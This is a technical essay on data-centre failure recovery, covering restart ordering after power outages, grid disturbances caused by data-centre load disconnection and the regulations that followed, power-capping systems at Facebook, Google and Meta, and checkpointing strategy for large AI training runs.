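Leaving a safe state needs as much design as entering it. In West US, the last tenth of the racks took almost two hours to reconnect, longer than the first nine-tenths. The control system was in an inconsistent state, and staff restored power in sequence to avoid disturbing the racks already running. After every rack had power, the computing servers needed another 12 hours.

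The order of recovery matters because each layer of equipment depends on another. In Ireland, many servers had power again at 11:54 Pacific time, but most of the network equipment was still off, so customers couldn't reach them. Enough of the network was back by 13:49. In West US, the computing servers couldn't finish starting until they had access to storage. A sensible sequence is therefore cooling, network, storage and then computing servers.

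Dependencies inside a layer are harder to spot. The power loss in West US affected six storage scale units, and four recovered normally. In the other two, many servers had to download essential files while starting, and the downloads were slow or timed out. According to Azure, the servers then entered a state for which no automated recovery action existed. Their behaviour on restart was undefined at that point, and engineers had to recover them by hand. A safety analysis should list everything a server needs from elsewhere before it can start, as well as the interlocks on a chiller.

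Restarting too many servers at once caused further delay. Azure's automated repair system was working, but the number of requests strained services shared across the region. Some servers needed several attempts, partly because the system didn't prioritise well between different kinds of fault.

Suppose 10,000 servers need repair, 1,000 of them storage servers, and the repair system can handle 20 a minute. The whole job takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. If the storage servers go first, they are all back in 50 minutes. If the system picks servers at random, the last storage server will probably wait for nearly the full 500 minutes, and so will any computing server that depends on it.

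Azure had a similar surge four days earlier, without a power failure. When engineers restored access to some storage accounts, the jobs that had been waiting all resumed together and overloaded an identity management service in the East US region. Automatic retries then spread the overload to West US. Engineers added capacity twice, but the retries used it up, so they removed all the traffic, let the servers recover and brought the traffic back gradually. A preset limit on simultaneous restarts would make the load return gradually from the start.

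Stored data can take the longest to recover. In Ireland, servers that had lost contact with the copies of their data tried to make new ones and ran out of space, so AWS brought in more servers by truck. When all copies of a volume had lost power at once, AWS could not confirm that they matched. It treated those volumes as suspect, although many were sound, and prepared recovery copies for customers to check. More than three days after the power failed, 98% of the recovery copies were ready. An orderly shutdown during the last minutes of battery power could have avoided much of this work.

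The designer also has to decide which controller runs the cooling when power returns. The fallback controller is the more cautious choice, because a warm hall with servers restarting in batches is rare in a learned controller's training data. The learned controller can take over again once temperatures and loads are back in their usual range.

Generator power also lasts only as long as the fuel supply. The West US site did not return to the grid until almost 44 hours after the transformer failed. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 10 MW would need about 110,000 litres of fuel to last that long.

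### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

The Virginia event began at about 7 pm, when a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to earth, failed on a transmission line and caused a permanent short circuit. Many transmission faults are temporary, so the line's breakers were set to disconnect it and then try reconnecting it three times from each end. Each attempt reconnected the short circuit and made the voltage dip again. The two ends made their first attempts at the same time, so those caused a single dip. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly.

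| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end makes its last attempt |

During the dips, the voltage near the data centres fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. A battery UPS can cover a gap of 66 milliseconds and then return its servers to the grid, but some of the data centres also counted the dips. A typical scheme allows two dips in a minute, and on the third it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this approach "3 strikes you're out".

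Counting dips makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips suggest that the grid is in trouble and each one uses some of the battery. Switching to generators too early uses a little extra diesel, while staying on a failing grid could leave the whole site without power.

About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, less than 16 seconds after the first. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. According to NERC, the data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of this load. Rotary UPS units contributed to the lasting loss because they, too, typically need someone to switch them back by hand.

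The timing of the line's reconnection attempts therefore mattered as much as the fault. If the second and third rounds of attempts had each come 45 seconds later, no three dips would have fallen within one minute. The margin would have been under half a second, however, and sites with other settings might still have switched to backup power. NERC recommends that grid operators consider voltage-sensitive loads when they set reconnection sequences.

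When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than the grid is using, so their generators speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In this event the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107% of its nominal value, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which keep the voltage up when demand is high.

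NERC did not consider these values dangerous. It was concerned that operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but had not expected to lose so much demand at once. Most of the load stayed off for hours, and its return caused no significant problems. A fast, uncoordinated return could have strained the grid by suddenly adding demand, so NERC wants agreements with large sites to limit how quickly they reconnect.

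### The larger event of July 2026

PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW of load in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a line there out of service and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power, the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30.

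The load disconnected in two waves. In the first, sites protecting themselves from the original fault dropped 2,970 MW. This raised the grid voltage, and the disturbance led another 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. The two waves add up to more than the net loss, perhaps because some load had already returned. A safety analysis of one building would miss the effect on other sites, because the building's own response worked.

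Engineers disagree about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argued that data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity, blames a lack of coordination. He argues that no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had matched the counting schemes to the way utilities reconnect their lines. Companies had also copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their sites tripped together.

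The 2024 figures support Savalia's explanation, since more than four-fifths of the lost load disconnected on the third dip. Bernabeu's seems to fit 2026 better, because PJM describes a large loss immediately after a single line failure, which a count of three dips doesn't readily explain. Dominion, the local utility, had only preliminary findings when PJM published that account.

### What regulators have required since

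The rules that followed mainly cover ride-through (staying connected during a disturbance) and better information for grid operators. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, lists seven actions for companies that plan and run the grid. For example, they should collect data centres' UPS settings and reconnection times and, where possible, test new sites by moving the voltage 10% up and down with the computers running. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions.

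Texas went further. Its utility commission approved ride-through requirements on 9 July, and they took effect on 1 August, according to POWER Magazine.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) six days before the July event. The order gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file a first set of mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads. A work plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

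*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts of the first set of standards, which cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. Owners would have to tell grid planners how their equipment trips, rides through disturbances and recovers, and update that information at least every 13 months. They would also have to follow grid operators' instructions, record disturbances and establish a process for setting their protection equipment. These standards don't set a minimum for ride-through, but PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027.

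The standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October but still needed approval from its board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

PJM does not want to wait for NERC's ride-through standard. On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year from 16 January 2027 or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load, so the rules for existing sites matter. Savalia warns that some installed equipment can't meet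 ride-through requirements and that some changes would take years.

A ride-through rule that covers only the computers would let a site keep its full computing load on the grid while its chillers trip, as Microsoft's did in Sydney, and the halls heat up. Meier lists the treatment of cooling load among the questions for NERC's next standard. Requiring chillers and pumps to ride through the same dips would cost more, but it would protect the halls as well as the grid.

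## Power caps at Facebook and Google

Many operators install more computers than their supply could feed if all ran at full power, so a data centre can overload its own wiring even when the grid is healthy. Operators rely on power caps to slow some of the computers before a circuit breaker trips. Facebook and Google have both published detailed accounts of such systems. Neither system is a learned controller, but each needs a rule for what a server does when it loses contact with the controller, and the two companies appear to have chosen different rules.

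### More computers than the supply can feed

*Dynamo* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2016) describes Facebook data centres in which a main switchboard supplied 2.5 MW to as many as four smaller switchboards, each able to pass on 1.25 MW. The four together could draw 5 MW, twice what the main switchboard could deliver. Operators call this oversubscription, and they do it because power capacity is expensive. *Dynamo* estimates that each megawatt costs $10 million to $20 million, and building it can take several years.

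Oversubscription works as long as the computers don't all peak together. Within a minute, the power draw of a single rack at Facebook could vary by about 32% (the 99th percentile), but that of a main switchboard varied by only about 3%, because rises in some racks offset falls in others.

Facebook fitted 8% more servers into one data centre with power caps as protection. Google oversubscribed some of its clusters by 9% to 25%. Microsoft's Azure cloud raised its oversubscription from about 6% to about 12% with a system that learns which customers' virtual machines can tolerate a slowdown, according to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026).

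### How long a breaker takes to trip

A breaker protects the wiring by cutting the power to everything downstream. It doesn't trip the moment the load passes its rating, and a small overload can last much longer than a large one. Facebook's measurements show how little time a capping system may have:

| Equipment | Overload | Time before the breaker trips |
|---|---|---|
| Panel feeding a row of racks | 10% | About 17 minutes |
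| Panel feeding a row of racks | 40% | About 1 minute |
| Main switchboard | 5% | As little as 2 minutes |
| Main switchboard | 15% | About 1 minute |

*Thunderbolt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) advises against relying on these delays. The delays depend on the breaker's design and the surrounding temperature as well as the overload, and overloads shorten the equipment's life. Many breakers trip sooner when they are warm, so a site that has lost its cooling may have less time than the table shows.

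A tripped breaker is a good safe state for the wiring because it needs no controller or network, but it cuts power to the servers, leaving them only the batteries. The outage can also spread, because moving the lost work to another data centre may overload the breakers there.

### Dynamo

Facebook's system, Dynamo, runs a small program on every server. Wu and colleagues call it an agent, although it learns nothing. Capping works like this:

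1. Every three seconds, a controller collects the power readings of all the servers behind one breaker and adds them up.
2. If the total passes 99% of the breaker's limit, the controller calculates the cut needed to bring it down to a target, typically 5% below the limit.
3. It takes the cut from the least important services first, and within those from the servers that draw the most.
4. The program on each affected server sets a cap through a feature of its Intel processor, which takes about two seconds to work.
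5. The controller removes the caps once the total has fallen below a third, lower level. The gap between the levels keeps the caps from switching on and off repeatedly.

Larger breakers have their own controllers, which check the load every nine seconds and act through the controllers below them. In Wu and colleagues' example, a breaker with a limit of 300 kW feeds two branches, each with a planned peak of 150 kW. If the branches draw 190 kW and 130 kW, the total is 20 kW too high. The upper controller cuts all 20 kW from the branch that exceeded its planned peak by giving it a temporary limit of 170 kW.

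Wu and colleagues report that Dynamo prevented 18 potential outages in six months. Some of those overloads might have passed before a breaker tripped, but at least one was serious. Servers in Altoona, Iowa, were starting up after an unplanned outage when user traffic surged, and the load on one switchboard rose to 1.3 times its normal daily peak. Dynamo capped power to three rows of racks and held the load below the limit until traffic eased.

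Caps of this size don't necessarily slow users down much. In a test on a few web servers, response times grew slowly until the caps had cut power by 20%, and faster after that. Facebook also used caps routinely, so that it could run processors above their normal speed whenever there was power to spare. In one cluster the caps came on seven times in 24 hours, for ten minutes to two hours each time. A controller that failed there could easily have done so while the caps were needed.

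Dynamo has a separate response for each kind of failure. If the program on a server crashes, a script restarts it. If a controller crashes, a backup in another location takes over. If a few readings are missing, the controller estimates them from similar servers nearby. If more than 20% are missing, it treats the total as invalid, takes no action and alerts a person.

The 20% rule prevents bad data from slowing healthy servers, but it leaves staff to handle a real overload. A main switchboard that is 5% over its limit may trip in two minutes. In Azure's West US outage, staff began their coordinated investigation 13 minutes after the transformer failed.

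Wu and colleagues describe no expiry time for a cap. The program on the server sets or removes a cap when a controller sends the command, so if every controller stopped sending commands, existing caps would probably persist and the other servers would stay uncapped. The backup makes this less likely. However, Facebook combined about 100 controllers for neighbouring equipment into a single program, and a bug that crashed it could remove the protection from many rows at once. The backup presumably runs the same code, so it could then crash for the same reason. Facebook reduced that risk by releasing software changes in four stages.

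### Thunderbolt

Google's Thunderbolt reads a meter close to the breaker once a second, instead of adding up readings from servers. It slows batch jobs, such as log processing, by restricting their processor time, and it exempts work that users are waiting for. The power used by the exempt work, the machines' idle power and any cooling on the same supply must therefore always fit within the limit together.

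When power reaches 98% of the limit, Thunderbolt cuts each batch job to 1% of its recent processor use. Li and colleagues allow five seconds for a cut to take effect, and they had observed that power in a nearly full cluster rises by no more than 2% of the limit in that time. A cut to 1% is safe but wastes a lot of available power, so it also activates a gentler rule with a threshold of 96%. While power stays above that threshold, Thunderbolt multiplies each job's allowance by 0.75 every second:

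allowance after n seconds = starting allowance × 0.75ⁿ

After five seconds a job has 24% of its starting allowance, and after 16 seconds it has 1%. Power usually drops below the threshold well before then.

Each command to slow down expires after a random time between 1 and 20 seconds, and the controller renews it every second while power is too high. Once the renewals stop, the machines return to full speed at different moments, which avoids a surge. Li and colleagues considered a separate command to resume, but it might never reach some machines if part of the network failed.

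The cap therefore lifts when machines lose contact with the controllers. If this happened to all the machines during an overload, every batch job could return to full speed within 20 seconds, and the breaker would be the next protection. Google runs four copies of each controller, with two active at once, so losing one doesn't interrupt control. The extra copies don't help if the network between the controllers and the machines fails.

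Thunderbolt handles lost meter readings separately. Google's meters and the network that connects them work about 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost nine hours a year without readings, and a broken meter can take days to repair. When readings stop, Thunderbolt uses the recent power draw and the length of the gap to estimate the risk to the breaker. If the risk is high, it blocks 20% to 50% of the processor cores on every machine, a method Google calls CPU jailing.

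The fraction to block, J, depends on the oversubscription, r:

J = 1 − g(1 / (1 + r))

Here g converts a share of peak power into the share of processor capacity that draws it. With 25% oversubscription, the machines can safely use 1/1.25, or 80%, of their peak power. Suppose a machine draws 40% of its peak power when idle, and its power draw rises linearly to 100% at full processor use. It reaches 80% at two-thirds of full use, so Google would have to block a third of the cores.

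Jailing limits how far power can rise, but it may barely reduce the power already in use. When Google blocked a fifth of the cores in a test, power fell only from 72% to 70% of the limit, because most machines were already using less than 80% of their capacity. In the first 130 days of 2020, overloads activated Thunderbolt three times and lost readings activated it twice. Five events are too few for a reliable ratio, but they suggest that lost readings deserve as much attention as overloads.

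A jailing command also expires unless the controller renews it, so Thunderbolt needs a working controller to keep machines at the low setting it uses when readings are lost.

### Keep the cap, lift it or lower it

A row panel with a limit of 190 kW might feed 550 servers that can each draw 380 W. At full draw they take 209 kW, which is 10% over the limit, and the breaker trips after about 17 minutes. If the controller stops communicating, the panel overloads only if the servers are busy enough to exceed the limit. Otherwise the alarm is false, because they would have stayed below the limit anyway.

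| Default on loss of contact | Real overload | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last cap | Safe only if the existing caps were already low enough | Usually harmless, but an old cap may slow servers for hours |
| Remove the cap | The breaker trips unless demand falls in time | No loss of speed |
| Drop to a low cap | The load stays within the limit | Servers slow down for no benefit |

Keeping the last cap looks like a reasonable compromise, but whether it works depends on when the controller fails. If the controller fails before the overload starts, there is no cap to keep. Even if it fails later, a system like Dynamo may have capped only the less important servers, leaving the others free to draw more power.

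A low cap has to be safe even if every server reaches it at once. If switches and other equipment without caps use 10 kW of the panel's supply, the cap can be no higher than

(190 − 10) / 550 = 0.327 kW

or 327 W per server. The calculation also has to work for every breaker further up, and there it may have to include the cooling. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a data centre belonging to Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called. Its planners divided each 3 MW switchboard into 2.7 MW for computers and 0.3 MW for cooling. If a controls failure sent the cooling to maximum and doubled its draw, only 2.4 MW would remain for the computers, so the low cap would have to be about 11% lower.

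A server can drop to a low power cap after losing its controller if it needs regular messages from the controller to keep a higher cap. A watchdog on the server lowers the cap if the messages stop. In Dimmer, Meta's newer capping system for AI training, a machine that no longer receives this "heartbeat" returns to a preset power limit that is safe for the whole site. Thunderbolt's commands also expire unless renewed, but the servers then return to full power.

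The watchdog has to act before the breaker does:

number of missed messages × interval + time to apply the cap < time to trip

If messages are due every five seconds, three missed messages trigger the cap, and the cap takes two seconds to apply, the load would be down after 17 seconds. A main switchboard that is 15% over its limit takes about a minute to trip, so that is soon enough.

The drawback is that a server can't distinguish a failed controller from a broken network. If the network fails everywhere at once, every server drops to the low cap within seconds, including those on rows with plenty of spare power. Services slow down everywhere, so moving work elsewhere doesn't help, and a large site's draw on the grid falls abruptly. When the network returns, the load can rise just as fast unless the servers return to full power at random times, as Thunderbolt's machines do.

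Whether the low cap is worth this cost depends on how often silence and overload coincide. Suppose a loss of contact lasts an hour, the low cap slows work by 20%, and a tripped breaker costs three hours of work. The low cap then costs 0.2 hours of work each time. Removing the cap costs 3p hours on average, where p is the chance that an overload trips the breaker during the silence. The costs are equal when

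p = 0.2 / 3 ≈ 7%

If overloads were as rare as at Google and unrelated to loss of contact, p would be far below 7%, and removing the cap would do less harm. But overloads and loss of contact may well share a cause. The surge at Altoona came during recovery from an outage, when controllers and networks are also more likely to fail. A milder low cap would also lower the break-even point, to 1% if it slowed work by only 3%.

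A designer could also vary the default with the load. Each message could include the cap to use if no further message arrives. Servers on a lightly loaded row would then keep their present cap, and those on a row near its limit would drop to the low one.

### Caps on AI accelerators

Meta used power caps to decide how many accelerators to buy. Its cluster has about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200s, which can draw up to 1,200 W each. In Meta's simulations of AI training, a cap of 1,000 W cut an accelerator's power by 17% and its speed by 5%, while a cap of 900 W cut power by 25% and speed by 12%. For the same total power, more accelerators with lower caps therefore did more work. Meta planned for 960 W each and later raised the cap to 1,020 W, which made training 2% to 3% faster.

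Ardestani and colleagues don't give the preset limit that machines return to when they lose contact with Dimmer. If it is the original 960 W, a false alarm would cause only that 2% to 3% loss, which would be a strong argument for the low default.

Large training jobs slow down more when power caps are uneven, because their accelerators repeatedly wait for the slowest one. Suppose a job on 1,200 accelerators running at 1,200 W each has to shed 120 kW. Taking 100 W from each would slow the job by less than 5%, while taking 300 W from each of 400 would leave those at 900 W and slow the whole job by about 12%. Dimmer therefore lowers the power of all the accelerators behind an overloaded device together, starting with the lower-priority jobs.

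The same effect makes a local loss of contact more disruptive. If one rack loses the heartbeat and drops to its safe limit, every other accelerator in the job has to wait for it, even if the job covers most of the site.

Dimmer acts when a device's average load over seven seconds reaches 97% of its limit. In one test, Meta lowered a limit by 22% and added a minute of heavy work. Dimmer put the lower-priority accelerators on their lowest permitted setting and held them there for six minutes after the extra work ended. Their servers' average power fell by only about 7%. A cap with such a narrow range can absorb a brief peak but can't make up for the loss of a large part of the power supply.

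Newer software sets caps that satisfy many limits at once, but it may respond more slowly. *nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) describes an NVIDIA method that recalculates every accelerator's cap at intervals, for example every 30 seconds, and responds to a sudden loss of supply only at the next recalculation. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a main switchboard at twice its limit trips in about 30 seconds. Calculating the caps took about a quarter of a second in a simulation based on data from more than 12,000 accelerators, so an operator could probably recalculate them much more often.

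AI serving, in which a trained model answers requests, leaves more room for oversubscription than training, because training uses nearly all the power available to it, according to *Lit Silicon* (2025). In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026), eight accelerators that could together draw 6,000 W share a limit of 4,800 W. Each has a cap between 400 and 750 W, depending on whether it is reading requests or generating answers and on how fast answers have to arrive.

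NVIDIA offers a trial in which four racks serve AI models within the power allowance of three. If all four caps disappeared, the racks could exceed that allowance by a third. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting the NVL72 inference power pilot*, the software sets caps through each server's baseboard management controller and can't operate on a server if that controller is unreachable. The guide also covers cases where the controller reports a different limit from the one reported inside the server. A safety test should therefore measure the actual power draw as well as read back the cap.

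### Power swings in synchronised training

Accelerators in a training job run at nearly full power while they compute, then drop close to idle while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts and repeat every second or so in some jobs. Swings that match a natural frequency of a power station's turbine shaft can damage the shaft.

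A power cap lowers the peaks in power draw but doesn't raise the troughs. The power draw of NVIDIA's H100 drops by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). From 700 W, that is a fall of 560 W, to 140 W. With a 560 W cap, the fall is still 420 W, so cutting peak power by a fifth reduces the swing by only a quarter. A controller that averages power over seven seconds is also too slow to follow swings that repeat every second.

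Operators can run useless calculations when power draw would otherwise drop. Meta's software can make each GB200 draw nearly 800 W this way and slows training by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues built a similar program, which reduced performance by less than 5%. NVIDIA has also given the GB200 settings for a minimum power draw, a maximum rate of change and a delay before power drops.

Smoothing the power draw with filler calculations or a minimum power setting could interfere with load shedding. If the cooling fails and staff pause a training job, either method may keep the accelerators hot. The response to a cooling failure should therefore turn the smoothing off. EasyRider avoids the conflict by smoothing the draw in the rack's power supply, so the accelerators can cut their power use at once while the draw on the grid changes over tens of seconds.

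Caps might even make the swings larger. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines in theory whether throttling under a shared cap could synchronize separate training jobs. If this happened in practice, their peaks would coincide, but oversubscription depends on jobs peaking at different times.

### A cap slows heating but does not remove heat

A power cap reduces the heat that servers produce but does not remove heat from the hall, so without cooling it only slows the warming, as in the Sydney example. If a liquid-cooled accelerator at 1,200 W would overheat in 30 seconds, the same accelerator at 900 W would take about 40 seconds.

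Dynamo and Thunderbolt also respond to electrical load, not temperature. If the cooling failed while the servers were drawing normal power, neither would act. A designer who wants caps to protect against heat has to add a temperature signal, preferably one that doesn't pass through the cooling controls.

When some cooling is left, a low enough cap can hold the temperature steady, but servers may not be able to reduce their power that far. In the Sydney example, the load had to fall to a quarter. In Google's tests on one Intel processor, Thunderbolt's method reduced the processor's power to 34% of its maximum. Intel's built-in limiter reached 22%, but system management tasks became sluggish near its lowest settings. Memory, fans and power supplies add heat that these processor limits don't control. To reduce power further than caps allow, operators have to switch servers off, which loses any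 unsaved work.

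## Checkpointing in large AI training runs

When the servers in an AI training job lose power, the job loses all progress since its last checkpoint. Large jobs save checkpoints often because, with thousands of machines working on one model, something breaks every few hours even when power and cooling work perfectly. Engineers are very good at recovering from these routine breakdowns, but many of their methods assume that most of the machines, the network and the storage are still running, which isn't true when a whole hall fails.

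### What a checkpoint contains

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, in small steps. In each step, the job's accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, pool the results and update the weights. A restarted job needs more than the weights to continue as if it had never stopped. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's checkpoints, which contain the weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the job's place in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the step count, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators.

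The optimizer state usually takes up the most space in a checkpoint because it includes running averages for every weight. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter, while the weights alone typically need two bytes per parameter.

A save usually goes like this:

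1. The job reaches the end of a step, so that every GPU's data belongs to the same step.
2. Each GPU copies its share of the data into its server's main memory.
3. The servers write their shares to storage. In an asynchronous save, training resumes while they do this.
4. The system marks the checkpoint complete once every share has arrived.

Lablup estimates that its checkpoint saves took 18 to 32 seconds. The storage averaged only 16% of its maximum write speed, but dozens of servers wrote at once, and the average write request spent 93% of its time in a queue. The team had also found a storage bottleneck with 60 servers that did not appear in tests with two to four, so designers who need to know how long a save takes should time it at full scale.

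### Llama 3 and its 419 interruptions

The best-known record of what stops a training job comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 47 of them for planned work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 interruptions were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
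| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| GPU on-chip memory or system processor | 36 | 9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1% |
| Server power supply | 3 | 1% |
| Everything else | 27 | 6% |

(These shares follow from the counts. Meta prints 30.1% for the top row, which doesn't match 148 out of 419.)

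The training job was interrupted unexpectedly once every 3.1 hours on average, although each GPU accounted for only about one interruption every six years. The job stopped so often because it needed all its GPUs at once. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

None of the listed causes is a failure of the building's power or cooling. In a newer Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 2 of 678 interruptions to system cooling. These records cover only a few months, so they are a poor guide to the frequency of a failure that might hit a hall once in several years. They do explain why engineers have put most of their effort into recovering from single faults.

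ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of three months, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Meta's 32,000-GPU run reached 95% to 97%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, gives a lower figure of 77% for a smaller run, which used 6,144 GPUs for almost 22 days and lost about an hour to each restart. The companies may not all count productive time in the same way, but slow restarts clearly reduce it.

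Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a training job on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the job into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the share of time spent training rises to 80%.

### How often to save

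Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost when something fails, but takes more time away from training. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) shows how to balance the two. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation.

Let S be the time a save holds up training, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saves take up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The fraction of time lost is

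S/T + T/(2M)

plus restart time, which doesn't depend on T. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−S/T² + 1/(2M) = 0

T = √(2SM)

For Llama 3, M was about 186 minutes. If a save held up training for one minute, the best interval would be

√(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

If each save pauses training for a minute, the best interval between saves is about 20 minutes. Saves and lost work then each take about 5% of the time, or 10% in total before counting restarts. Meta lost less than 10% in total, so its saves probably paused training for much less than a minute. With a ten-second pause, the best interval drops to about 8 minutes and the loss to about 4%.

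Checkpointing at an interval modestly off the optimum adds little lost time. Lablup calculates an optimum of 45 minutes for the main phase of its run, but the job saved only every 134 minutes, which raised the lost time from 1.3% to 2.2%.

The formula assumes that failures come at random and at a steady rate, that the system notices each one immediately, that a save is short compared with the time between failures, and that the last checkpoint survives. Young noted that failures tend to cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed a fault when they haven't.

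A shared power or cooling failure breaks all of these assumptions except, perhaps, immediate detection. Machines in an overheating hall fail within minutes of one another. If one failed every five minutes, the formula would give an interval of about three minutes, and the job would spend a third of its time saving. The storage might also be about to fail.

The formula also barely accounts for rare disasters. Adding one hall-wide failure to Llama 3's 419 interruptions would shorten the best interval by about a second. But if that failure destroyed every checkpoint, the job would lose up to 54 days of work on 16,384 GPUs, or 21 million GPU-hours, compared with about 2,600 for an average failure at the 19-minute interval. Protection against a hall-wide failure therefore depends much more on where the checkpoints are stored than on the interval between them.

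### Stored and emergency checkpoints

A stored checkpoint is one that the job finished writing before the failure. It is useful even if nothing works at the moment of failure, as long as the storage survives and can be reached again later.

An emergency checkpoint is one that the job starts writing after the trouble begins. It can save the work done since the last stored checkpoint, but the servers, the network and the storage all need power and tolerable temperatures until it finishes. The condition is

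time to notice + time to finish the step + time to save < time until power or cooling gives out

Suppose the job detects the problem after 10 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds, as it does on average at Meta, and the save takes 32 seconds, as in Lablup's slowest phase. The total of 62 seconds fits within a battery life of about four minutes, as in West US, provided that the network and storage have batteries too, but it exceeds the 30 seconds that ASHRAE cites for liquid-cooled chips that lose coolant flow.

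Existing systems mostly handle easier cases than the loss of all three controls. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), the WeChat-YATT training system tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need its machines back. Power, network and storage are all working at that point. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate service that Reflection AI uses to finish writing a checkpoint after the training job has crashed. This helps when the software fails, but the service still needs a running server.

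The value of an emergency checkpoint depends on the interval between regular ones. If a run saves every 19 minutes, an emergency checkpoint preserves about 10 minutes of work on average. When AWS's Virginia data centre overheated, cooling took 21 and a half hours to return, so losing another 10 minutes would hardly have mattered. With Lablup's longer interval, an emergency checkpoint would preserve more than an hour of work. In either case, a safety analysis should rely on the stored checkpoint and not assume that the emergency one will succeed. Operators shouldn't delay an orderly shutdown of the storage servers to wait for it.

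An emergency save also helps by shedding load, because GPUs draw much less power while they wait for a checkpoint. In the Llama 3 run, such pauses could change the site's power draw by tens of megawatts at once. Load does not fall this way if smoothing software fills the pauses with useless calculations.

### Copies in memory

Storage is slower than memory, so newer systems keep recent checkpoints in the servers' main memory. Gemini is a 2023 checkpointing system unrelated to Google's AI model of the same name. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the system places copies in the memory of several servers and schedules the copying so that it interferes little with training. If one server fails, its replacement can get the data from another.

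ByteDance's system does this after every step and also uses the servers' solid-state drives. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary save to storage. For single faults, this nearly eliminates the trade-off behind Young's formula.

Just-in-time checkpointing, introduced in 2024, saves a training job's state only after something has failed. Large jobs usually train several copies of the model on different data, so when one GPU fails, another often holds the same weights and optimizer state. The surviving GPUs save that state, and the job restarts from it. *PHOENIX* (2026) puts the lost work at no more than one small batch. This emergency checkpoint works because the failure leaves most of the machines running.

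| Where the newest copy is | One server fails | The hall loses power | The hall is out of use for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed server's own memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Another server's memory in the hall | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Surviving GPUs, with a just-in-time save | Survives if another GPU holds the same data | Survives only if the save finishes on battery power | Survives only if the save goes to another site |
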